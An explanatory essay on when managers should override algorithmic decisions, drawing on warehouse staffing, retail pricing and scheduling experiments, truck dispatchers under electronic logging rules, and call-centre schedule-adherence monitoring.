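Correcting a forecast by hand can hide the cause of the error. TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers* describes an example from the same initiative, in which Amazon's system kept getting its forecasts wrong for some basic fashion products. Herbrich, then at Amazon, could not believe that white socks were hard to predict and ordered a review of the data. It found 58,000 colour categories, many created by misspellings and unusual spellings. Once Amazon standardised the colours, the forecasts recovered. If buyers had quietly adjusted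 the sock orders every week, the socks would have stayed in stock, but the spelling mistakes might have stayed in the system. Finding the problem still required someone who knew enough about socks to doubt the forecasts.

### What a fair trial would look like

Amazon could compare enforcement with advice by randomly assigning shifts to one or the other. Managers would have to follow the software's recommended moves on some shifts and could change them on the rest. With enough shifts, quiet and hectic ones would be split about evenly between the two groups.

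Each draw would have to cover the whole building, since moving three packers affects both the area they leave and the one they join. One shift can also leave a backlog for the next, so it might be better to draw lots for whole weeks and leave the first day of each out of the results. The software should stay the same throughout, or the effect of an update could be mistaken for an effect of enforcement.

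Managers would still need a way to stop the system in an emergency, but Amazon should still count those shifts as enforced. Otherwise the worst shifts would drop out of the enforced group, making the software look better than it was. The manager who had enforcement suspended within minutes shows how easily this could happen.

The trial should measure late packages, packages that circle the building, hours worked, injuries and how many times each worker has to move. The hours should come from records that managers cannot edit, because some of them had been hiding hours. Amazon should also judge managers on the results of the whole building during the trial. If it judged them on their own areas, they would be tempted to keep spare people, and the results of the advisory shifts would partly reflect that temptation.

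A second experiment could look only at the disputed moves. Managers would give a reason for each override they requested, and the system would grant half the requests at random. Amazon could then compare the outcomes of granted and refused requests for each reason. The results would be rougher, because a move in one area affects neighbouring areas and a manager who expects a refusal may look for a loophole. But they might show, for example, that managers are usually right about brief lulls and usually wrong to hold on to spare packers. If so, Amazon could slow the software's response to lulls and enforce only the moves out of overstaffed areas.

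## Store and pricing managers who change automated decisions

Several retailers have run randomised experiments comparing profits with and without managers' overrides, a kind of test that could settle Amazon's dispute with its warehouse managers. Overrides made money in some cases and lost it in others, depending largely on what information the managers had that the software lacked. Nearly all of these experiments concern stock and prices. Store managers also decide when people work, and a change that costs the shop money may still be right for the staff.

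### From a sales forecast to a shift

A shop's schedule usually begins with an estimate of how much work there will be. *The Future of Retail Grocery Store Labor* (Fisher and Gallino, 2022) draws on interviews with senior executives at 15 large retailers, mostly grocers, to describe the usual method. The retailer forecasts the amount of each activity, such as scanning items or filling shelves, mostly from past averages for the same day of the week. It then multiplies that amount by the time one unit takes. One retailer assumed that a cashier scans 25 items a minute, so it would need four cashiers if it expected 6,000 scans between five and six o'clock. Another kept 2,500 time standards for its shops.

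A few retailers set payroll at a fixed percentage of forecast sales. The drawback is that 100 bottles of $20 wine bring in twice as much as 100 bottles of $10 wine but take no longer to shelve.

Most often, head office gave each shop a monthly payroll budget. The store manager divided it among the hours of the week and decided who would work them, sometimes using software such as Kronos to keep the schedule legal.

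A manager can step in before or after the software draws up the shifts. Workday's *Labor Demand Forecasting*, a manual for one such program, describes how users can apply a multiplier to the forecast for a season or a special event. A multiplier of 1.2 for the day of a football match would raise that day's forecast by a fifth, and the program would then calculate staffing needs from the new figure. If a company reserves this step for head office, the store manager can only edit the finished schedule, for instance by moving a shift or giving it to someone else, which leaves the forecast unchanged.

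Some schedule corrections can wait until the day itself. Fisher and Gallino describe a retailer whose customer numbers depended partly on the weather. It scheduled enough people for the upper end of the forecast. A few hours into the day, when it could better predict how busy the shop would be, it texted everyone working there an offer to go home early, and enough people always accepted.

### Experiments on stock and prices

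Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer. Its software recommended removing underperforming products from particular shops, but its head-office buyers, known as merchants, rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months, the retailer followed the software in a random selection of shops and the merchants in others, covering more than 30,000 products. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

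The merchants did much better with products new to the market, where their overrides raised profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an account from Kushwaha's own university. The software had no sales history for a new part, but merchants talked to the manufacturers, who already knew how it was selling because car dealers buy from them for warranty repairs. Most of the products were older, so the losses on those outweighed the gains on new ones.

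In a later experiment at a US car-parts chain, 24 merchants could change the sales forecasts for some 17,500 products, but the software still made the inventory decisions, using the merchants' figures (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*). Letting merchants change the forecasts raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with leaving the software alone.

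Managers may do better to edit what goes into the software than to change its output, since a merchant who knows that a part is about to sell well may be bad at working out what this means for hundreds of shops. But nobody randomly assigned merchants to one method or the other, and the two experiments covered different sets of products at different times, so the method may account for only some of the difference.

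The most detailed results come from two experiments that Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ran at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, and reported in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*. Each week, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who each look after a part of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then lower the price further, but their discount has to be the same in every country. Pricing managers approve the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products and check only the overall level of discounts, so they are unlikely to catch a mistake on a single product.

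The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk, Zalando included only the half of the managers' discounts that its own forecasts rated worse for profit, and blocked them for random groups of products. The second lasted 13 days and covered 650,000 products in eight countries. This time Zalando blocked every discount in the random groups, whatever its rating. The results show how blocking changed sales and profit on the products that managers wanted to discount:

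| Discounts blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worse-rated half | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −39% | −38% | −13% (not clearly different from zero) |
| Second experiment: worse-rated half | −27% | −21% | +11% (not clearly different from zero) |
| Second experiment: better-rated half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The 237% figure is so large partly because these products earned very little with the discounts in place. The researchers split the products into two groups by rating, and one group lost money on average.

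The worse-rated half in the second experiment contained the same kind of discount as the first experiment, but the gain from blocking it was far smaller and might be due to chance. So Zalando has good evidence that the better-rated discounts made money, but much weaker evidence of how much the others lost. Two weeks is also rather short for judging a discount, because a coat that does not sell at the higher price may need a bigger discount later.

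### Which recommendations managers reject

A high rate of overrides does not show that managers are wrong. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) repeat a story from a 2010 book by Fisher and Raman about a consumer electronics company that gave its experts an inventory tool. After a year, they were overriding its recommendations more than 80% of the time. The story includes no comparison of profits, and the tool may have been poor, although the story is usually told as a warning about stubborn staff. In the 2025 car-parts experiment, merchants changed the forecasts for about four-fifths of established products, and profits across the trial rose.

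In an observational study, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca analysed seven clearance sales at Zara, where a tool recommended prices to the manager responsible for each country. A pilot in 2008 had increased revenue by almost 6%, but managers often ignored the tool after Zara introduced it more widely in 2010. They were more likely to depart from its recommendation when the stock would take longer to sell. The researchers think managers focused too much on unsold stock, as they had under the old system, while the tool was designed to maximise revenue.

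Zara then changed the screen to show the expected revenue, which made no significant difference by itself. When the company also added a reference point that helped managers interpret the figure, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%. Zara did not choose these managers at random, so something else may have contributed to the increase, but the change was inexpensive and left managers free to disagree.

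Managers may also trust the software at the wrong times. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, the abstract of a research talk about a field experiment, describes store managers who delayed recommended orders, placed orders the software had not recommended, and ordered more than it suggested. They followed it least when its forecasts were most precise, and were more inclined to follow it when demand was hard to predict and their own judgement would have been most useful. The researchers call this a "compliance trap". The pattern does not come from a randomized comparison, and the abstract gives no figure for the trap's cost.

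The pattern may not be general. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes research in which users made smaller adjustments as the algorithms improved, but reacted more strongly to bad forecasts from an AI system than from a traditional one. People might notice that a tool has improved over the years but still misjudge which current products it handles well.

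*Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) is the study closest to the work of a shop supervisor. According to the summary in *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (Kwon, 2024), it examines how managers can increase a store's labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. This supports the view that overrides can help, but does not show that they help on average. The summary doesn't mention random assignment or the size of the effect, and the study was still a working paper in 2026.

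Without random assignment, a comparison between shops can easily make overrides look more effective than they are. Lau (2026) argues in *Why Your Best Managers Ignore Your Scheduling System*, published on a software vendor's website, that the restaurant managers who rewrite schedules are often the most experienced and run the best-performing branches. If so, branches with many overrides would look productive even if the overrides did nothing.

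### When a correction adds more error than it removes

Suppose a tool forecasts how many staff a shop will need each day. Its errors average zero and have a variance (here, the average squared error) of 16, so a typical forecast is wrong by about four people, the square root of 16. Of that variance, 9 comes from local events the manager knows about, such as a street market, and 7 from things that nobody in the shop could predict.

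A manager who corrected perfectly for the local events would reduce the variance to 7. But real managers misjudge how many customers a street market will bring, and sometimes they change a forecast that was fine. These mistakes are a new source of error, or noise. If they are unrelated to the error that remains, their variance is added to it:

- with noise of variance 4, the total is 7 + 4 = 11, an improvement on 16;
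- with noise of variance 12, the total is 7 + 12 = 19, which is worse than leaving the forecast alone.

The manager knows about the same events in both cases. Letting the manager change the decision helps only if the noise is smaller than the 9 that the manager can remove. So a company can lose money by letting its managers use their local knowledge, even when that knowledge is valuable.

Kesavan and colleagues did a similar calculation with the forecasts from the 2025 experiment. If the merchants corrected fully for what they knew, as in the example, the published figures imply that they removed about 2,065 from the variance and added about 296 in noise, a favorable ratio of about seven to one. This is consistent with the rise in profits.

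The example also helps explain why the studies disagree. When a car part is new, much of the software's error comes from things merchants can find out by asking a manufacturer. After the part has been on sale for ten years, its sales history already contains most of what the merchants know, so they have little left to correct but can still make mistakes.

Zalando's rule that a discount must be the same in every country probably adds noise. A manager may be right that a coat needs a lower price in Sweden, but the discount will also apply in Spain, where the coat might have sold well without it. When Zalando blocked the managers' discounts, prices varied more between countries.

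Managers can also add noise by habit. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people predicted demand with an algorithm's help. They tended to make the same compromise between their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they knew something the algorithm didn't. For example, if the software recommends ten staff and the manager expects to need 14, a manager who always meets it halfway will schedule 12. That leaves the shop two people short on the day of a street market, when it needs 14, and overstaffed by two on an ordinary day, when it needs ten.

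The calculation leaves out money, however, and Kesavan and colleagues found that a more accurate forecast is not necessarily more profitable. If being one cashier short loses a shop more in sales than an extra cashier costs in wages, a manager who always adds one person may make the forecast less accurate but the shop more profitable. The same reasoning applies to stock. The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle* describes store managers who override forecasts for fruit and vegetables because they fear empty shelves, and treats this as an obstacle to cutting waste. Whether these overrides reduce profit depends on how much the shop earns on each lettuce it sells and loses on each one it throws away.

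### Allowing only some overrides

If some overrides help and others hurt, a company would do best to block only the harmful ones. This would be more selective than the general enforcement Amazon planned for its warehouses. The Zalando researchers suggest using the rating from their experiments. For each discount a manager proposes, software predicts the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. The company could then block the discounts with the worst ratings.

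The rating depends on the company's own predictions, which the manager may be trying to correct. If a manager notices a new fashion that the software has missed, the rating could be wrong about the discount that is most needed. Even so, it separated good discounts from bad ones fairly well on average. The researchers attribute this to safety limits on the pricing algorithm, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. The company's predictions sometimes favour a larger discount than these limits allow, and a manager can exceed them. If this is the main reason, Zalando might get part of the same benefit by loosening the limits.

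Managers may also behave differently once they know about the filter. The category managers in the first experiment did not know that Zalando was blocking their discounts. If they found out, some might take more care over their proposals, while others might stop looking for products to discount.

In the car-parts experiment, the company could have chosen by product instead. Changes to the tenth of products with the highest total margin (profit per sale times number sold) produced about two-thirds of the gain from all the merchants' changes. Changes to the top three-tenths produced slightly more than the whole gain, because changes in some of the lower groups lost money. Merchants changed the forecasts for low-margin products almost as often as for high-margin ones, so they could have saved a lot of time by leaving the low-margin products to the software. But the researchers sorted the products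 after seeing the results, so the company would need to test the rule on new data before relying on it.

Other designs leave the choice to the manager but try to improve it. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people could better judge when to depart from the algorithm if they knew which inputs it used. A store manager who knows that the forecast already includes the weather has less reason to add staff because it looks sunny. For fresh food, Food Trade News (2025) describes systems that can cap an order when the forecast for a promotion is much higher than past sales in similar conditions. Someone can still order more by explicitly overriding the cap. This extra step makes the manager stop and think, though one who fears empty shelves may soon learn to click through it.

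### What profit leaves out

A merchant who keeps a slow-selling car part is guessing about sales, but a store manager may change a shift without disagreeing with the sales forecast. Three of the retailers that Fisher and Gallino interviewed took particular care of their staff, for example by matching a mother's shifts to the hours her children were in school. If the software schedules her at the till until six and the manager lets her leave at three, the schedule fits the forecast less well. A company that judges overrides only by how closely staffing follows demand would count this as a mistake.

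It may still pay off. Fisher and Gallino say these three retailers generally had low staff turnover and excellent financial results, although profitable companies can also better afford to be generous. Another chapter of Kwon's dissertation examines how inconsistent schedules can make workers late or absent more often. Software that keeps moving shifts to match demand could therefore leave the shop short of staff on the day.

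The best test of this comes from the clothing retailer Gap. WorkLife Law's *Stable Scheduling Study Report* (2018) says that part-time retail workers' schedules typically changed every day and every week, with three to seven days' notice. In an experiment in 28 shops, 19 adopted several practices intended to make work more stable. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Stable scheduling in retail is good for business and workers*, these included an app that let workers swap shifts without a manager. The scheduling company Soon's summary, *What Happened When a Retailer Randomized Stable Scheduling?*, reports that productivity rose by 5.1%, with sales up by 3.3% and labour down by 1.8%.

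Gap tested several practices together in its randomised experiment, so the separate effect of shift swaps is unknown. All 28 shops already gave two weeks' notice of schedules and had stopped using on-call shifts. The experiment suggests that a shop can take more account of its workers' lives without losing money, but it did not directly test overrides.

Managers also edit schedules to stay within a budget. Fisher and Gallino heard that after a retailer's operations staff had calculated how many hours the work required, the finance department would cut the total by some percentage. The amount of work stayed the same, so shops left discretionary jobs such as cleaning undone. A store manager who removes a shift to meet the budget may think the software's forecast is correct, even though the change could look like a disagreement with the forecast in the records.

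Asking for more staff hours can be risky for the manager. Managers at some shops could argue for a bigger budget if they expected to be busy, but their bonus could then rise or fall depending on whether the extra work came in, so a cautious manager might prefer to run short of staff.

Managers can also use schedule changes to reward favourites. A manager might give one worker Saturday off because her father is ill and another because he is the manager's friend, and the edited schedule would look the same. None of these retail studies measures how often managers reward favourites. One article, republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, describes measuring workers' control over their schedules by counting how often managers grant requests for time off or changes in availability. An average would not reveal favouritism, since a manager who grants 80% of requests may be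 refusing the same two people every time. To detect it, the company would have to compare similar requests from different workers.

### When the company records or blocks an edit

Researchers have written much less about what happens to these exceptions once a company starts monitoring them. Amazon's retail buyers became reluctant to override forecasts when they had to justify each change, and store managers might react the same way if their schedule edits were logged. The mother could then finish early only if her manager was willing to have another override on record.

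If the log only counts edits, it doesn't distinguish between a shift moved because a worker's child is sick and one moved because the manager distrusts the forecast. If managers can record "worker's request" as the reason, the company can exclude those changes when it evaluates the software, and can check whether managers favour some workers. But workers may not want their employer to keep a record of an illness or a custody dispute. Some would rather tell a manager they trust, who can move the shift without recording why.

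A regular need can become part of the software's instructions. If the mother can't work past three on weekdays, the software can schedule around that, and she keeps the arrangement when a new manager arrives. This does not work for a need that comes up on the morning of the shift.

If the company blocks edits, a manager can still let someone leave early without reporting it. The schedule will then show a cashier who was not there, and if the shop coped, the software may learn from a staff count that is too high. Under a fixed budget, managers can move hours around, as Cecilia did at Booklore, but they may have to take any extra hours for one person from somebody else.

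Gap's app instead lets workers arrange shift swaps themselves, which saves the manager time and gives a manager with favourites less influence. Workers still have to find a colleague willing to take the shift, which may be hard on a Saturday night. The app can only offer the shift to someone else, whereas a manager could decide to run the shop with one person fewer.

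## Truck dispatchers and electronic driving logs

Truck dispatchers assign loads to drivers and follow them until delivery. They have less freedom to adjust workers' schedules than store managers, who can let a cashier leave early without telling the scheduling software. Federal law in the United States limits drivers' hours, and a device in most long-distance trucks records them. Regulators required the device in order to keep tired drivers off the road, but it also let dispatchers see what drivers were doing in much more detail.

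### The limits and the device

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, limits drivers' hours. According to its *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*, a driver carrying goods may drive for up to 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty. All of that driving must fall within 14 hours of coming on duty, and a meal or a nap does not normally extend the 14 hours. Drivers also need a 30-minute break from driving after eight hours at the wheel, and they must stop driving once they have been on duty for 60 hours in seven days or 70 in eight.

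Drivers used to record their hours by hand in a paper log. The sociologist Karen Levy explains in *Data Driven* that many logs were inaccurate because of how carriers, the companies that run the trucks, pay drivers. Carriers pay by the mile and pay nothing for hours spent waiting to load or stuck in traffic. A driver who lost time at a warehouse could make up the lost pay by driving longer and leaving the extra time out of the log.

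Since December 2017, most truck drivers who must keep records of their working hours have needed an electronic logging device. It automatically records the date, time, location, engine hours, miles, driver and carrier, according to *ELD Rule And Driver Harassment*, a page from Matrack, a company in the business. The law requires only that the device store data about working time for inspectors to retrieve, according to The Wall Street Journal's *'Data Driven' Review*. Carriers can add software that tracks the truck minute by minute and sends the driver reprimands for braking too hard.

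Many carriers added more monitoring than the electronic logging mandate required. Levy's *Labor Under Many Eyes* compares the mandate to a law requiring everyone to own a phone that makes calls. Hardly any phones on sale only make calls, so people would end up with cameras and GPS as well. Similarly, the logging device is often one module in a fleet management system that also records speed, fuel use and departures from the recommended route. Regulators knew that many firms would buy these fuller systems and included them in some of their estimates of costs and benefits.

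The largest carriers had often installed logging devices years before the law required them, so the mandate is not why those companies began monitoring drivers. The mandate had more effect on smaller firms, which had to buy the equipment and could then add management software with little extra effort.

### What dispatchers came to know

Danny Derrick, who started driving in 1968, used to call his dispatcher collect from a payphone at about ten each morning. In *Trucking's State of Surveillance*, a 2023 report by the trucking magazine *Overdrive*, he recalls that he would give his name as Abraham Lincoln or Robert E. Lee and say where he was. The dispatcher refused the call if Derrick was roughly where he should be, so nobody paid for it. If he was far off, the dispatcher accepted the charges and scolded him.

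That dispatcher learned only one thing a day about the truck, from the driver's report. Levy studied what happened when dispatchers began to get more information. She visited four firms, mostly between 2011 and 2014, and talked to drivers at about two dozen truck stops. Some drivers still used paper logs, and others had already switched to electronic ones. She interviewed more drivers after the electronic-log mandate.

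Her best-known example is a message exchange that the trucking magazine Land Line printed in 2013. One afternoon, a dispatcher repeatedly messaged a driver for about 90 minutes, sometimes a minute apart, asking why the truck was not moving. The driver answered that he was asleep. The dispatcher, who could see his log, replied that he had driving hours left. When the driver reported a bad storm, the dispatcher wrote back that the Weather Channel was showing a "small rain shower in your area".

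The dispatcher used the log to dispute the driver's tiredness and the weather map to dispute the storm, but neither was strong evidence. Ari Waldman, reviewing Levy's book for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend each other's work, notes that "having hours" means only that the law does not yet require rest. A driver with six hours left may have slept badly, and the road where the truck is parked may be flooded even if the map shows only light rain in the area.

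Drivers were used to making these judgements themselves. Many told Levy that they were the captains of their ships, with millions of safe miles behind them. In a 2023 Overdrive interview, *Truckers 'canaries' in the tech coal mine*, she says that carriers have come to value people who can analyse data and find inefficiency, sometimes at the expense of knowing how the work is done. Her interviewer, the driver Paul Marhoefer, described the new kind of boss as a technocrat who can run a computer but doesn't know what a fifth wheel is (it couples the trailer to the truck).

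Magazines print exchanges like this because they are outrageous, so this one shows what the system made possible but is weak evidence of what usually happened. Marhoefer may also remember too fondly the good old boys of the 1980s, who ran small fleets and broke the same rules as their drivers. And dispatchers have customers waiting and cannot simply believe every excuse. But a dispatcher who doubts a driver now has data to check his account against, which a dispatcher in 1968 did not.

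Levy also found companies that used the same systems gently. These tended to be firms that wanted to keep experienced drivers, and some chose not to collect all the data the software could gather. Marhoefer thought he had received seven raises since electronic logs came in, and called the change a mixed bag.

### Five hours at a loading dock

Suppose a driver comes on duty at six in the morning with a route that needs ten hours of driving. She drives three hours to a warehouse and waits there from nine until two in the afternoon for the staff to load the trailer. The remaining seven hours of driving would bring her to the customer at nine in the evening, but her 14 hours run out at eight, even though ten hours of driving is within the 11-hour limit.

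With a paper log, the driver could falsely write that her day had started at seven. The log would then show a 14-hour day with a four-hour wait, and an inspector would need something like a time-stamped receipt to prove otherwise. Falsifying the log was illegal, but common enough that a dispatcher could promise the customer delivery that evening without asking how the driver would manage it.

If a truck sets off at six, its electronic log records the movement. FMCSA's *How does the Electronic Logging Device (ELD) rule address harassment of drivers* (2017) explains that the driver and the carrier can make limited edits, but the original record remains and the driver has to certify the log. The original record would therefore be evidence against a false start time. The device is less useful for checking what the driver did while parked. A dispatcher could press her to record an hour of loading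 as rest, and the truck's movements would look the same.

The dispatcher can also foresee a late delivery. By one o'clock, after a four-hour wait, any further delay will push the delivery past the window. The dispatcher still has time to call the warehouse, move the appointment or arrange for another driver to take over on the way. Large carriers can avoid the wait more easily because they keep spare trailers at their customers' sites, where a driver can leave an empty trailer and collect a full one. Small carriers often cannot afford spare trailers, according to MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, and their drivers have to wait.

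The current rules allow the trip if the truck has a sleeper berth. Drivers may split their rest into two periods totalling at least ten hours, one of at least two hours and the other of at least seven hours in the berth. Neither period then counts towards the 14 hours. If the driver rests for the whole five-hour wait and later sleeps for at least seven hours in the berth, her window closes at one in the morning instead of eight in the evening, so she can deliver at nine.

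This option can leave her with less driving time the next day. The seven hours she drove after the wait still count, so if she sleeps for only seven hours, she will have four hours of driving left in the morning. To get a full 11 hours, she has to take ten hours off. She also can't use the option if she had to help with the loading or keep moving the truck forward in a queue, because she was then on duty.

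Other exceptions help less. Drivers may add up to two hours in adverse driving conditions, but a delay at a warehouse does not count. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has confirmed that trucks from before the 2000 model year do not need an electronic logging device, so Derrick can still keep a paper log in his 1999 Western Star, but he has the same limits on his hours as other drivers.

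A trial could eventually solve the problem more directly. It would let drivers pause the 14-hour window for up to three hours a day, including time on duty at a pickup or delivery. In the example, the window would then close at 11 p.m. In August, FMCSA (2026) reported that nine drivers had completed a preliminary test and that the full trial, with 256 drivers, would start in 2027. The agency plans to watch whether warehouses respond by keeping drivers waiting longer. This seems a real danger, because the pause makes a delay less of a problem for everyone except the driver, who may still be waiting unpaid.

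Electronic logs can also help the carrier by recording how long its trucks wait. If a dispatcher can show that a warehouse held the carrier's trucks for five hours on each of the last six visits, the carrier has a stronger case for charging the warehouse for the delay or refusing its loads. Levy, who is critical of the electronic logging mandate, counts this among its possible benefits.

### Fewer hours violations, more speeding

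The Department of Transportation predicted in 2015 that the electronic logging mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested this prediction in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, using millions of roadside inspections and federal crash records from January 2017 to September 2018. They compared small carriers, most of which had waited for the mandate, with eight large ones that had adopted the devices earlier. Anything that affected all trucking, such as a busy year for freight, should have shown up in both groups.

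The University of Arkansas's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* reports that single-truck carriers had 43% fewer hours violations after the mandate, but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely. It describes this as offence displacement, in which people commit less of the monitored offence and more of another.

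The evidence on crashes is weaker. The University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* reports that crashes rose 11.6% for independent owner-operators and 9% for carriers with two to 20 trucks. The 11.6% comes from comparing average weekly crashes in 2017 and 2018, and part of it could reflect more trucks on the road. After allowing for freight volumes and other differences, the researchers concluded that crashes at small firms had not fallen relative to those at large firms and may have risen. That is a poor result for a safety measure, although the data end less than nine months after the mandate began.

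The study provides limited evidence about dispatchers because its clearest effects were at carriers with one truck, where the owner is usually the driver and no manager watches the log. These drivers had no dispatcher telling them they had hours left, so the fixed window and pay by the mile were probably enough to make them speed up. A dispatcher may add to that pressure or relieve it, for instance by moving a delivery to the next morning, but the study did not measure which.

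### What the harassment rule forbids

Drivers had worried about harassment long before the mandate took effect, and the final rule banned it. According to FindLaw's *Harassment of drivers prohibited*, a carrier may not use information from the device in a way that it knew, or should have known, would make the driver break the hours limits or drive while too ill or tired. The rule expressly lets carriers monitor productivity as long as this does not lead to harassment. The devices must also have a mute function so that messages do not wake a driver in the sleeper berth.

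FMCSA can penalise harassment only if it finds that the driver committed a violation. If the driver in the Land Line exchange had received those messages today and stayed in bed, the carrier would not have broken this rule, however often the dispatcher wrote. The carrier might have broken it if he had given in and driven exhausted. But his complaint would have to describe the violation, according to FMCSA's *What information must be submitted in a harassment complaint?* (2019), so he would be reporting his own offence.

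A separate rule against coercion covers more, since it applies to customers and freight brokers as well as carriers and does not require the driver to commit a violation, according to FMCSA's *What are the differences between harassment and coercion?* (2017). Overdrive's *FMCSA update on 'Prohibited Coercion of Drivers' amid widespread ELD cheating reports* (2026) summarises April 2026 guidance that describes three steps: someone asks for a trip that would break a safety rule, the driver objects on those grounds, and the other party threatens or punishes the driver. Threats to cut a driver's miles or assign worse routes count. The driver has 90 days to complain in writing.

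A dispatcher can follow both rules and still make a driver miserable. Asking every few minutes why the truck is parked is neither harassment nor coercion if the driver stays parked and the dispatcher makes no threats. The rules do give drivers a reason to say "I am too tired to drive safely" rather than "I'm sleeping," because the first answer identifies a violation that the trip would cause, while the second leaves the dispatcher free to argue.

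### Companies that alter the log

These protections depend on accurate logs. In 2026, drivers alleged that companies in the Super Ego network had manipulated logging devices so that drivers could far exceed the limits on driving time. One of the carriers, Prime Route, denied wrongdoing. If the allegations are true, company staff were falsifying logs electronically, as drivers once did on paper, but the drivers no longer decided when they were too tired to continue.

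Regulators and politicians have responded by targeting the logging devices and the edits to drivers' logs. FleetOwner's *GHOSTRUCK Act introduced to strengthen ELD record oversight* (2026) reports on a bill introduced in June targeting changes made to the logs from abroad. In November, FMCSA removed 133 devices from its approved list, its largest single removal, according to Lockridge's *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (2026).

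In *CVSA study links ELD tampering to nearly 56% higher crash rate*, Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in December that carriers that inspectors had cited for tampering had a crash rate nearly 56% higher. Tampering may cause crashes by keeping tired people at the wheel. But a company that falsifies logs may also neglect its brakes, so the figure does not show how many crashes honest logs would prevent.

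Software companies are using the scandal to sell their products. Motive's *What is a chameleon carrier* argues that the dispatchers in the Super Ego case had a lot of control and little supervision, and that someone at the top of a company should be able to see what happens at the dispatch level "without asking". Motive sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, which ignores the possibility that the people at the top wanted the logs altered. Still, the system would monitor dispatchers much as they have monitored drivers, and a record of dispatchers' messages could help a driver prove coercion.

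### Cameras, scores and coaching

The speeding that Scott and colleagues found is the best argument for monitoring more than drivers' hours. A fleet system that also tracks speed could catch a driver who makes up for a lost hour by driving at 80 miles an hour. Scott and colleagues advise carriers to watch for drivers who accumulate unsafe-driving violations.

Carriers now have many tools for monitoring drivers. Levy describes cameras that use AI to detect fluttering eyelids or a nodding head and then sound an alarm or flash lights at the driver. The alert doesn't depend on a manager, who could not act fast enough. Other data, such as hard braking and lane changes without a signal, go into scorecards that rank drivers against their colleagues. Fleet managers still have to explain these scores.

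For example, two drivers might each brake hard four times in a month. One drove 10,000 miles on motorways, a rate of 0.4 events per 1,000 miles. The other drove 4,000 miles making city deliveries, a rate of one event per 1,000 miles, or 2.5 times the first driver's rate. Some of the difference is due to the city route, which the dispatcher assigned. A manager who coaches the second driver on his braking without looking at his route may be blaming him for the effects of the dispatcher's decision.

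A manager who watches the video can see that a car cut in front of the truck, dismiss the event, and perhaps thank the driver for reacting quickly. But a manager with 80 drivers and a queue of clips may find it quicker to send everyone the standard lesson. When software also chooses the clips and delivers the lesson, the manager may hear about a driver only after their score has fallen far enough to threaten a bonus or a job.

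In Overdrive's 2023 survey, readers rated cameras inside the cab as having the worst balance of benefits and drawbacks among the eight kinds of tracking technology they used. Most of these readers were owner-operators or ran small fleets, so the result may not hold for company drivers. Still, it suggests that managers who want to coach drivers from video start with little goodwill. Levy cites experiments in which firms introduced logging devices alongside different programmes on pay and company culture and got different results. She concludes that the effect depends heavily on what managers do with the data.

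Dispatch software can match loads to drivers by location and remaining hours much faster than a person can, and it could have detected the warehouse delay as soon as it threatened the delivery. But if the software treats every legal hour as available, it repeats the mistake of the dispatcher in the Land Line exchange across the whole fleet. Someone has to be able to accept a driver's word that she is too tired and take the load away without recording a refusal. The harassment rule covers actions by the carrier, so a company probably could not avoid it by having software send the messages.

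## Call-centre team leaders and real-time monitoring

Call centres were timing their staff to the second long before truck dispatchers could see on a screen that a driver had parked. Team leaders supervise agents, who answer customers' calls, emails and chats. A leader can see what every agent is doing at any moment, but someone else writes the schedule, and software increasingly scores the calls. The leader still has some say over which lost minutes to excuse, which figures to follow up and what to tell an agent about a bad score.

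### What a team leader sees

A separate planning team, known in the industry as workforce management, writes the schedule. Planners forecast how many calls will come in, and software fits shifts, breaks and training around the forecast. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023) bases its account of this process on the manuals of Genesys, a company that says its software manages 720,000 workers. The manuals show what employers can do with the software, but not how many employers use it in these ways.

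Genesys can redraw the schedule during the day if the forecast changes. Paid breaks are optional by default, so the software leaves one out if it clashes with a meeting or training session. A leader who books an agent for training might therefore make her miss a break without meaning to.

During the shift, a dashboard shows the team leader each agent's status, such as on a call, finishing paperwork after a call, or at lunch. The software records some status changes automatically, and agents enter others by choosing a code. Agents usually have to request a break, and the team leader can refuse. The dashboard can also rank the team by calls handled, average call length or time unavailable. After a call, the software may add a transcript and a score.

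### Late for lunch

Schedule adherence is the share of scheduled minutes that an agent spends in the planned activity. In an example from Dialpad's *What is schedule adherence?*, an agent who follows the plan for 430 minutes of a 480-minute shift has an adherence of 90%.

Suppose an agent works from nine to five, which is 480 minutes, with lunch scheduled from 12:00 to 12:30. A difficult call overruns by 15 minutes, so she takes lunch from 12:15 to 12:45. She is on the phone for the first 15 minutes of her scheduled lunch, then at lunch for 15 minutes when she is scheduled to take calls. She is off schedule for 30 minutes in total, so her adherence is 450/480, or 93.75%. She misses a 95% target, although she did as much work and took as much lunch as planned.

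She could have met the target by eating faster and coming back at 12:30. Only 15 minutes would then have been out of plan, and her adherence would have been 96.9%. She could also have hurried the customer off the phone.

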